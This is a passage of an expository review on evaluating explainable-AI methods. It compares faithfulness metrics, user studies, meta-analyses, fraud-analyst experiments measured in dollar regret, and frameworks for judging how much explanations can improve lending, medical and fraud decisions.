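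Liedeker and colleagues conclude that the metrics don't supply complementary information. That may be right, but each dataset had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals. A model with seven inputs and so few examples will pick up chance patterns that fail on new cases, even if the metrics carry some information. The study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. The study is good evidence that none of these metrics can replace asking people, but weaker evidence that the metrics are unrelated to what people think.

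*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* reports similarly weak links for systems that answer questions and cite supporting sentences. Seventy-five people rated ten systems from a public leaderboard and five artificial ones. Most correlations between automatic scores and these ratings were below 0.5. For the leaderboard's main score, the correlations were moderately positive at first but fell as newer systems were added, in some cases below zero. Goodhart's law predicts such a decline, but only five people rated each system.

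Participants in both studies mostly gave opinions. Liedeker and colleagues never asked anyone to use a counterfactual, for example to work out how to get a different result. A metric that fails to predict ratings could still predict how well people use an explanation, and ratings can be a poor guide to that.

### Tests with people that mislead

Predicting a classifier's outputs is also a substitute for the real task, because few people use a model to predict what it will do. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from prediction tasks still hold when people make their own decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals,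 and the other listed the ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised.

In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% preferred the similar meals. In the second, 102 people judged the meals, most of them with the AI's advice. Of those who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted the AI more with them. Yet when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists.

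A designer who relied on the prediction task would have seen no difference in accuracy, and one who went by the decision-makers' preference would have chosen the ingredient lists, with which people caught fewer of the AI's errors. But when the AI was right, people did slightly better with the lists (81% to 78%), so overall accuracy was nearly the same (about 74% with similar meals and 73% with lists). Showing similar meals is clearly better only if the AI errs more often than it did here, or if its errors are especially serious.

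Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences reversed because people have to study the explanations to predict the AI but can skip them when making their own decisions. In a follow-up, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, which also forces them to pay attention, and eight preferred the similar meals. The group was small, but the finding suggests that even a standard interview technique can change which explanations people prefer.

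People can also be as satisfied with an empty explanation as with a real one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose when retirees should claim US Social Security benefits. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best ages after each. A third received nothing else. Another third also received a "placebic" explanation with no new information, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest received a reason they could reuse, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim late to get larger monthly payments. They all then took a test of ten new cases without help.

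The average error on the test was 2.5 years for people who had received real reasons, 2.9 for those with no explanations and 3.1 for those with placebic ones. Real reasons were significantly better than placebic ones. Compared with no explanations, they led to significantly higher bonus payments, which rewarded accuracy, but not to a significantly lower average error. Even so, the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent.

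Some of the other survey questions were more informative. People who felt the practice had prepared them, or the explanations had given them insight, tended to make smaller errors (correlations of −0.39 and −0.32). However, they had seen their test results before they answered, and neither rating differed significantly between the real and placebic explanations. A lender that asked its loan officers whether they liked an explanation tool could easily miss a difference that it would find with a short quiz.

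A good task score can also give a misleading impression of the explanation's quality. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), participants found explanations from integrated gradients less helpful than explanations written by people, yet performed best with the integrated gradients explanations. The paper suggests that these unconvincing explanations made participants more sceptical, so they were slower to accept wrong answers. If so, clearer explanations might have led to worse decisions.

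### How much explanations improve decisions

A single experiment can be unrepresentative, so the average over many is a better guide for a lender deciding whether to expect any benefit. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Including an explanation with the AI's output made no significant difference.

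This is indirect evidence, because the experiments with explanations also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AI systems. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) made a more direct comparison between people who received an AI's advice with explanations and people who received the advice alone. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If the accuracy of a lender's officers has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is a gain of one to two points. The estimate was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

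A small average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers and found that explanations tended to be associated with better results than either person or AI achieved alone when participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right. Without that feedback, explanations were associated with worse results. This is discouraging for lending, where an officer may wait years to see whether a loan is repaid and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

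More recent evidence on generative AI is more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. They found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They describe this analysis as exploratory. It tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and it can't separate the effect of explanations from the effects of other features shared by the experiments that included them.

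These meta-analyses sort experiments by whether there was an explanation, or by its type, and not by how faithful it was. They give a lender reason to expect little benefit from adding explanations, but they don't show whether explanations with better scores would help more.

### The case for faithfulness

Faithfulness scores predict usefulness poorly, but *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* gives a reason for a lender not to drop them and use whichever explanations its officers like. Suppose an explanation is both faithful and convincing, and the model is then swapped for one that reaches the same output in a different way. The explanation is now false, but readers find it just as convincing, so a survey of their satisfaction could not detect the change.

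Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that an explanation can mislead people about decisions that matter. They built a model for bail decisions that used features it should not have, and an explanation that replaced those features with more acceptable ones. Experts in law and criminal justice were far more likely to trust the model after reading the explanation than after seeing the model's actual rules. Auditors are supposed to catch such models, so giving them a reassuring explanation can do more harm than giving them none.

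A good faithfulness score doesn't always protect against this. Lakkaraju and Bastani use a common definition of fidelity, which treats the explanation $E$ as a small model of its own and measures how often its outputs match those of the original model $B$:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\ell(E(x), B(x))\bigr]$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. They prove that an explanation can score a perfect 1 and still be misleading. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone from one postcode, and that in the lender's files everyone from that postcode rents and everyone else owns a home. The explanation "the model refuses renters" matches every decision. An auditor who looked only at fidelity would never learn about the postcode. An auditor who altered one feature at a time would, because changing the postcode changes the decision and changing "rents" to "owns" does not.

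The same example shows a weakness in tests of usefulness. People who had read the false explanation would predict the model's decisions perfectly on any sample of past applicants. They would be wrong only about a homeowner from the refused postcode or a renter from any other, so the test would reveal the problem only if it included such a person.

### Where faithfulness is necessary and where it is enough

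Some researchers define faithfulness in terms of usefulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, defines an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. This makes faithfulness easy to test, but the result depends on the observer. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all a classifier's parameters would be entirely faithful but far too complex for anyone to use. If faithfulness means only accuracy about the model, whether someone needs it depends on what the explanation is for.

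| Use | Is faithfulness necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Yes, at least about the fault | No, the engineer must also see what the fault is |
| Auditing | Yes | No, the explanations must cover the cases where the fault shows |
| Refusal letters | Yes, by law in the United States | No, the reasons must also be ones the applicant can use |
| Learning a task | No, if the explanation is true of the task | No, the model may be wrong |
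| Decision support | Only where users can't check the explanation themselves | No, users must also notice errors and act on them |

An engineer can treat an explanation as a hunch and test it by changing the suspect feature, so a false explanation wastes time but doesn't lead to a wrong repair. If the explanation omits the real fault, though, the engineer has nothing to test, so debugging still needs faithfulness. In the fox experiment, participants saw which regions the classifier had used but still couldn't tell why it failed, so faithfulness alone isn't enough.

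Refusal letters in the United States must give the model's actual reasons. They are also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications, and a faithful letter can fail at that. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation like SHAP's assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the unnamed factors would remove all 4 points, while correcting one of the named factors would remove at most 3. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the letter.

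Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one doesn't always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking would name neither. The lender has to decide which purpose of the letter should determine the order of the reasons, and it can't use a faithfulness metric to make that choice.

Someone who uses an explanation to learn a task wants to know about the world rather than about the model. For example, the advice to claim Social Security benefits late if you expect a long life is useful because it is true of the program, regardless of how a calculator reaches its answer. If a model is mistaken, a faithful explanation of it would teach the learner the same mistake.

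The best evidence that explanations can support decisions without being faithful to a model comes from experiments that simulated the AI, so there were no inner workings for the explanations to reflect. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the AI solved mazes with 80% accuracy, and the explanations marked its supposed route. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could catch the error by looking at the maze. The AI that judged meals was also simulated, and its explanations raised people's accuracy from 68% to 74%.

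But the researchers had designed the explanations so that errors were visible in them, such as a route that went through a wall or a food that was wrongly identified. A wall-free route drawn to hide a wrong answer would have been just as unfaithful and much less useful. Explanations of this kind help when users can check them and when they reveal the model's mistakes. A loan officer can check whether the debts in a file are recorded correctly but can't verify whether debts of that size make default likely, so for that part of the decision the explanation has to be faithful to the model.

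## What a poor fit to the task costs

A lender that chooses an explanation method by the wrong metric loses nothing if every other method would have led its officers to the same decisions. If another method would have led to better decisions, the loss depends on the size of the improvement and the number of decisions the officers make. Two experiments on fraud detection show how hard it is to measure that improvement. The same three analysts reviewed orders from the same online retailer in both, but the experiments gave different impressions of whether explanations help.

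### Two experiments on fraud

The retailer's model gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves orders that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the orders in between, where the model is least certain, using details such as the addresses, the items and the card's history.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had the analysts review past orders in three stages. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the order's data. In the second, they also saw the model's score, and in the third, they also saw an explanation from LIME, TreeInterpreter or TreeSHAP. TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP are feature attribution methods for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they pointed to fraud and green if they pointed away from it. The researchers chose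 the orders so that about half were fraudulent.

With the data alone, the analysts were right about 62.0% of the orders. Adding the score cut this to 51.0%, about as good as guessing. With explanations, accuracy partly recovered, to 56.5% for TreeInterpreter, 58.6% for LIME and 59.7% for TreeSHAP. Jesus and colleagues conclude that all three methods improved accuracy over the score alone, but by their own statistical tests the gains could be due to chance.

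The artificial fraud rate also affects which condition looks best. If a share $r$ of the orders is fraudulent, then

$$\text{accuracy} = r \times \text{share of frauds caught} + (1 - r) \times \text{share of legitimate orders approved}$$

With the data alone, the analysts caught 35.9% of frauds and approved 84.3% of legitimate orders. With LIME they caught 27.0% and approved 89.9%. If half the orders are fraudulent, these rates mean the analysts judge 60% of orders correctly with the data alone and 58% with LIME. But only about 15% of the orders that reach the retailer's analysts are fraudulent, and at that rate the same behaviour gives 77% with the data alone and 80% with LIME. The analysts might behave differently if they expected less fraud.

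In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) ran a second experiment that was closer to the analysts' real job. They kept the true fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also added two placebos, a list of randomly picked features and a list of irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. Each of the seven conditions had 500 orders, compared with 200 or 300 in the first experiment.

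### Counting mistakes in dollars

The most important change was to the metric. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but the retailer loses more from a large order than from a small one, and more from approving a fraud than from blocking an honest customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured dollar regret, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

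$$\text{regret} = \frac{\sum_{\text{blocked legitimate}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v_i \;+ \sum_{\text{approved fraud}} \alpha\, v_i}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}} (1 + \lambda)\,v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of order $i$. The researchers set the other quantities from the retailer's data and from conversations with the analysts. A customer's future purchases are worth $\lambda = 3$ times the current order. A customer whose order is blocked has a $\beta = 0.5$ chance of not completing the purchase some other way, and a $\delta = 0.1$ chance of never coming back. Approving a fraud costs $\alpha = 3$ times the order's value, which covers the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. (The paper lists this weight as −3 because it treats the cost as negative revenue. In a formula for losses it has to be positive.)

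Approving a legitimate $100 order is worth $400, including future purchases. Blocking it loses $50 of the current sale on average and $30 of future sales, a total of $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 order loses $300.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. If the analyst decided every order correctly, they would earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. The table compares four ways they could earn less.

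| Analyst | Frauds approved | Legitimate orders blocked | Accuracy | Loss | Dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 16 | 76% | $3,680 | 10.8% |
| Blocks six fewer legitimate orders | 8 | 10 | 82% | $3,200 | 9.4% |
| Catches six more frauds | 2 | 16 | 82% | $1,880 | 5.5% |
| Approves everything | 15 | 0 | 85% | $4,500 | 13.2% |

The second and third analysts are equally accurate, but the third's improvement on the starting point is almost four times as large in dollars. The last analyst does no work and has the highest accuracy and the highest losses.

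### What the explanations changed

The second experiment's results resemble the first two rows of that table. When the analysts saw the model's score, their accuracy rose significantly, but they caught no more fraud than before, so dollar regret barely changed.

| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
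| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| … with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| … with LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| … with random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| … with irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

None of the explanations significantly changed dollar regret or accuracy compared with the score alone, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret. These differences could be due to chance, but an evaluator who judged the methods by accuracy would have chosen the one with the worst result in dollars.

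The score saved 28 seconds per order. About 22 of those seconds came from the drop in escalations, because the researchers add ten minutes for each escalated order. Two of the explanation methods offset part of that gain, with TreeInterpreter slowing the analysts by about 14 seconds per order and TreeSHAP by about 16.

The analysts nevertheless felt more confident in their decisions with explanations. In a longer version of the paper, released in 2022, Amarasinghe and colleagues report that the analysts gave the top confidence rating to 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The analysts rated the information in the placebo arms far lower, so they weren't simply impressed by any explanation. Their opinions were still a poor guide to which method to use, because they liked LIME least in the first experiment but were most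 confident with it in the second.

The dollar figures depend on the weights, some of which are rough guesses. Amarasinghe and colleagues recalculated regret with a range of values for each weight, including fraud costs from one to six times the order's value, and found no significant difference between arms for any combination.

The experiment has more serious limits. Only three analysts took part, although no others were available for this work. They all went through the arms in the same order, with TreeSHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last. TreeSHAP may have slowed the analysts partly because explanations were new to the screen, and by the end the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. At least one analyst carefully checked the explanations against the data, which might not happen on a busy day. The analysts also didn't get the feedback on their decisions that they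 would get at work, so they had little chance to learn when to follow an explanation.

The effect on regret was not significant, but it may not be zero. Each arm contained about 75 frauds. The share of frauds the analysts caught was about ten percentage points lower with the real explanations than with the score alone, a difference of only about eight orders per arm. An experiment would need about 2,000 orders per arm, about 300 of them fraudulent, to detect a drop of that size four times out of five.

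It is also unclear which change made the experiments disagree. Without any explanation, the score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic fraud rate misled the analysts in the first experiment, which is plausible, but they also changed several other things between the two. They describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Neither experiment found a reliable improvement in decisions over the score alone, but they differ in how easily a reader could conclude that there was one.

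### How much there was to gain

An explanation can fail to improve decisions because it is poor, because people misuse it, or because the task left little room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) separates these causes by comparing people with an ideal reasoner that knows how often each outcome follows each combination of facts and always takes the action with the best expected result.

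The main example is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Forgoing the biopsy scores $\epsilon$, a number between 0 and 1, whether or not the patient has the disease. Suppose that 30% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows only this rate can biopsy everyone, for an average score of 0.3, or no one, for a score of $\epsilon$.

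If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the better policy is to biopsy no one, which scores 0.5. With perfect information, the doctor would biopsy only the patients with the disease:

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

Perfect information is therefore worth 0.15 per patient. If $\epsilon$ is 0.9, perhaps because the procedure is risky and the disease is mild, biopsying no one scores 0.9 and perfect information raises this to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93, a gain of only 0.03. An evaluator can calculate this gain before recruiting any doctors, and no explanation could help an ideal decision-maker, or one who already does as well as the best fixed policy, by more than that.

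From hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimate that ideal use of the available information would raise the score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, when $\epsilon$ is 0.5.

They define three values. Let $R_X$ be the ideal reasoner's average score when it knows the features of each case, $R_\varnothing$ its score when it knows only the overall rates, and $R_H$ its score when it knows only what people decided without the explanation. Let $B_1$ and $B_0$ be people's own average scores with and without the explanation. Then

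$$\text{theoretic} = R_X - R_\varnothing \qquad \text{human-complementary} = R_X - R_H \qquad \text{behavioral} = B_1 - B_0$$

The theoretic value is the most that the information in a case could add. The human-complementary value is the part of that value that people's decisions don't already capture. The behavioral value is what the explanation adds when people use it, and an evaluator needs an experiment to measure it.

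Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, 30 of whom have the disease, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. Without an explanation, the doctor biopsies 20 of the 30 and 7 of the 70 healthy patients. The average score is (20 + 73 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.565. The ideal reasoner, if told only the doctor's decisions, could do no better than follow them, so $R_H$ is also 0.565. If the features contain perfect information, the human-complementary value is 0.65 − 0.565 = 0.085. Now suppose an explanation leads the doctor to biopsy 23 of the 30, and still 7 of the healthy patients. The score rises to 0.58, so the behavioral value is 0.015, less than a fifth of what was possible.

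The behavioral value can also exceed the theoretic value. With $\epsilon$ at 0.9, the doctor's original decisions score 0.857, which is worse than never performing a biopsy. An explanation that only made the doctor stop performing biopsies would raise the score by 0.043, more than the 0.03 that perfect information is worth to the ideal reasoner. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people the overall rates might have helped as much.

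None of these scores for the ideal reasoner includes the explanation, because the reasoner would learn nothing more about the outcome from it. An explanation method computes its output from the features and the model's prediction, and the ideal reasoner already has both and knows how they relate to the outcome. Guo and colleagues prove that $R_X$ stays the same when the explanation is added. In the fraud experiments, an ideal analyst with the full order data would have had no use for TreeSHAP, or even for the model's score.

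The proof assumes that the reasoner has every input the model uses. If the retailer's model used a customer's browsing history and the analysts' screen left it out, an explanation that mentioned the history would give even an ideal analyst new information. When people have all the inputs, explanations can help only those who fall short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues describe two ways people fall short. Some misread the features, and an explanation may make the relevant ones easier to use. Others judge the odds correctly but choose the wrong action.

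A reanalysis of two earlier experiments shows how the values help to interpret a result. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left a lot to gain, and heat maps of the important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the gain may have come from something other than the explanations' content. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own decisions had missed, and had little or no effect on accuracy. Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot without explanations could have predicted this. (They also apply the framework to explanations of a language model's internals.)

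The same calculation can be applied roughly to the fraud case. If fraudulent and legitimate orders are worth the same on average, approving everything gives a regret of 13.2%. The analysts with the score had a regret of 8.9%, so better information could remove at most another 8.9 points, and perhaps fewer, because the order data may not be enough to identify every fraudulent order. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relies on the same signals as the analysts, in which case an explanation that points to those signals would add little to what the analysts already know.

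To use the framework, an evaluator needs records of what really happened, which a lender lacks for the applicants it refused. There must also be agreement on how serious each mistake is. When that is in doubt, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the values under a range of weightings and using the worst case. With images or long texts, where no two cases are the same, the evaluator also has to group similar cases together. Otherwise the ideal reasoner could memorise the outcome of every case and appear perfect.

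### The price of choosing badly

Once an evaluator has a behavioral value for each option, the cost of a wrong choice follows directly. Let $V(m)$ be the average value per decision with explanation method $m$, after subtracting costs such as the users' time, and let $N$ be the number of decisions. Then

$$\text{cost}(m) = N \Bigl[\max_{m' \in M} V(m') - V(m)\Bigr]$$

where $M$ is the set of available options. The cost is zero for the best option and positive for the rest.

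The set $M$ should include "no explanation". Otherwise, a comparison of LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter will produce a winner even if all three make decisions worse. In the fraud experiment, showing the score alone led to lower average regret than any of the three, and took less time. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that wasn't statistically significant. Meta-analyses also put the average benefit of explanations near zero, so leaving them out is often worth serious consideration. A lender that has to send refusal letters can't leave out explanations for its applicants, but it can for its officers.

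Suppose a retailer's analysts review 100,000 orders a year and their time costs $36 an hour, or one cent a second. If TreeSHAP adds 16 seconds per order and changes nothing else, using it instead of no explanation costs 16 cents per order, or $16,000 a year.

The possible cost of worse decisions is much larger than that of the delay. Perfect decisions earn an average of 0.85 × $400 = $340 per reviewed order. LIME's regret was 2.7 percentage points higher than that of the score alone, a difference the experiment couldn't distinguish from chance. If the difference were real, it would cost $9.18 per order, or $918,000 a year, although this figure depends on the rough estimate that an approved fraud costs three times the order's value. A retailer that looked only at the statistically significant results would count the cost of the delay but miss this possible loss.

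Better evidence costs money too, and the retailer should pay for it only if it might change the choice. Suppose an explanation method is equally likely to add $2 per decision or to lose $1, compared with no explanation. On average it adds $0.50, so a retailer that can't test it should adopt it. A perfectly reliable test would let the retailer adopt the method only if it works, for an average gain of $1, so the test is worth up to $0.50 per decision. That comes to $50,000 for a retailer with 100,000 decisions ahead of it, but only $500 for one with 1,000. Real tests make mistakes, so they are worth less.

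In this case, testing one method against no explanation, with 2,000 orders in each arm and about a minute per order, would take 67 hours of analysts' time and cost about $2,400. The main expense would be designing the test, preparing the data and building the screens. Tests in medicine are more expensive, because the users are specialists and each case takes longer. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) says that researchers often settle for laypeople or simplified tasks partly because tests with experts need considerable resources. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared two formats of explanation with a bare diagnosis, using 2,020 assessments by 101 radiologists.

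Ruling out poor explanation methods before involving users can save money. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (AIhub, 2023), by the team that ran the second fraud experiment, describes a way to do this. It adds a stage to Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels, in which an algorithm tests whether the explanations contain the information the task requires. If a program can't use a method's explanations to separate fraud from honest orders any better than it could without them, the retailer might leave that method out of the trial. But Guo and colleagues warn that the amount of information in an explanation may not predict how much it helps people. An explanation with little information of its own can still direct someone's attention to the right part of the file.

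### Explanations as a safeguard

A poor fit can do more harm when an organisation relies on explanations for safety. Regulators have encouraged makers of medical AI to provide them, partly so that clinicians can notice when a model's reasoning is wrong. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report an experiment by Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan that tested whether explanations help clinicians do this.

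In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own they were right 73% of the time. They then saw a model's ratings for further patients, and half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. For some patients, the ratings came from a deliberately biased model. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

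With an ordinary model, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. With a biased model, it fell by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, such as areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. The clinicians could see this evidence that something was wrong, but most of the loss in accuracy remained. Jabbour interprets this to mean that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model.

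The explanations may have recovered a little of the accuracy lost to biased models. The best estimate is a gain of 2.3 points, but the margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The participants also worked from written cases in a survey, and they might notice more with a patient in front of them or after training with the heat maps.

A hospital's conclusion also depends on which options it compares. Suppose it uses the biased model for 1,000 assessments. If it compares only "heat maps" with "no heat maps", heat maps look like the right choice because they prevent about 23 errors. But clinicians would still make about 91 more errors than if they had no model. A hospital that skipped a check for bias because it expected clinicians to spot problems in the heat maps would end up with those extra errors. The check could be as simple as comparing the model's error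 rates for patients above and below 80, which requires only past records and would probably have exposed this bias without any explanations.

### Losses that stay local and errors that spread

When a retailer or a hospital picks the wrong method, the damage is limited to its own decisions, and it may discover the mistake. A retailer learns that it approved a fraudulent charge when the card's owner disputes it, and can switch the explanations off the same day. When a researcher publishes a misleading ranking, other people make the decisions based on it, and the researcher may never hear how those decisions turned out.

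In a hypothetical case, 50 lenders each make 10,000 decisions a year. Method B is better than method A by $0.50 per decision for 30 of them and worse by $0.50 for the other 20. A researcher who compares the methods correctly across all the lenders will rank B first. If every lender then uses B, the 20 for whom A is better lose $5,000 each a year, or $100,000 in total. No ranking of averages can prevent this loss, because it comes from applying an average to individual lenders. If the researcher mistakenly ranks A first and every lender uses A, the other 30 lose $150,000 in total instead. The mistake therefore adds $50,000 a year to the total loss, ten times the $5,000 that one lender can lose by choosing the wrong method for itself.

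Local testing reduces both kinds of loss. If 40 of the lenders run their own reliable trial before choosing, only the other ten depend on the ranking. But lenders are least likely to run a trial when a published result seems to make one unnecessary. Amarasinghe and colleagues worry that practitioners may deploy methods based on studies with simplified tasks, which tend to overestimate how much explanations help.

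Errors also spread among researchers when a faulty metric becomes standard, because they design new methods to score well on it and abandon those that don't. The 2018 randomization tests gave many researchers a reason to avoid Guided Backpropagation, and others took years to show that the tests had favoured noisier methods. The harm from such a mistake is hard to estimate because it includes research that no one did.

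The same evidence can therefore be enough for a practitioner but too little for a researcher. The second fraud experiment used all the analysts available for the job and the retailer's own orders and costs. Decisions were slower with explanations, and there was no sign of a benefit, which is a sound reason for this retailer to leave the three kinds of explanation off the screen for now. To claim that explanations don't help fraud analysts at other companies, a researcher would need more than three analysts, more than 75 frauds per arm, and more than one retailer.

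## Choosing which metrics to use

The retailer in the fraud experiments could base its choice on its own analysts, orders and costs, but most people who choose an explanation method have much less information. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. The most common reason for picking a method was that it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%), followed by its popularity (47.1%). Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it.

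The respondents varied just as much in how they checked their explanations. To do so, 44.1% compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility, while 35.3% used quantitative metrics and four people ran a user study. Almost a quarter had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. They may be right, but people who had never heard of the metrics or had no time to use them would have given the same answers.

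Many researchers say they evaluate faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Based on the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since the model's answers matched a human reader's in 88% of a sample of only 25. The survey also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

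### What people say they need

One way to choose metrics is to ask people what they want from an explanation. Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainability to rate twelve criteria from 1 to 5 for up to six usage contexts. Each expert considered one of five applications: investment advice, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. The table gives their average ratings for eight of the criteria in three contexts. Translucence means that the explanation states its own limits, and completeness here means that it covers everything the model uses.

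| Criterion | Model improvement | Decision support | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Communicating uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Translucence | 4.06 | 4.11 | 4.43 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.94 | 3.97 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Compactness | 3.42 | 3.31 | 3.03 |
| Interactivity | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.89 |

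Completeness changes rank the most, from last of the twelve criteria for decision support to third for auditing. This makes sense, because an auditor looking for a forbidden feature needs a full account of the model, which a loan officer deciding on one applicant can do without. The order of the top four criteria for decision support is less certain, because only 0.18 points separate them. Liao and colleagues also surveyed 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets. These workers rated interactivity only seventh for decision support, behind criteria such as uncertainty, translucence and faithfulness.

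The experts' ratings differed significantly between usage contexts but not between applications. However, only about seven of the 35 experts rated each of the five applications, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between lending and diagnosis. The result is a good reason to start from the usage context when choosing metrics, but it is only weak evidence that the application can be ignored.

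A more serious objection is that the ratings are opinions about hypothetical tasks, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these may not match how people behave. In the experiment with photographs of meals, most people who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the one that was less helpful for catching errors. The ratings can help in choosing what to test first, but they aren't evidence that an explanation with more of a highly rated property leads to better decisions.

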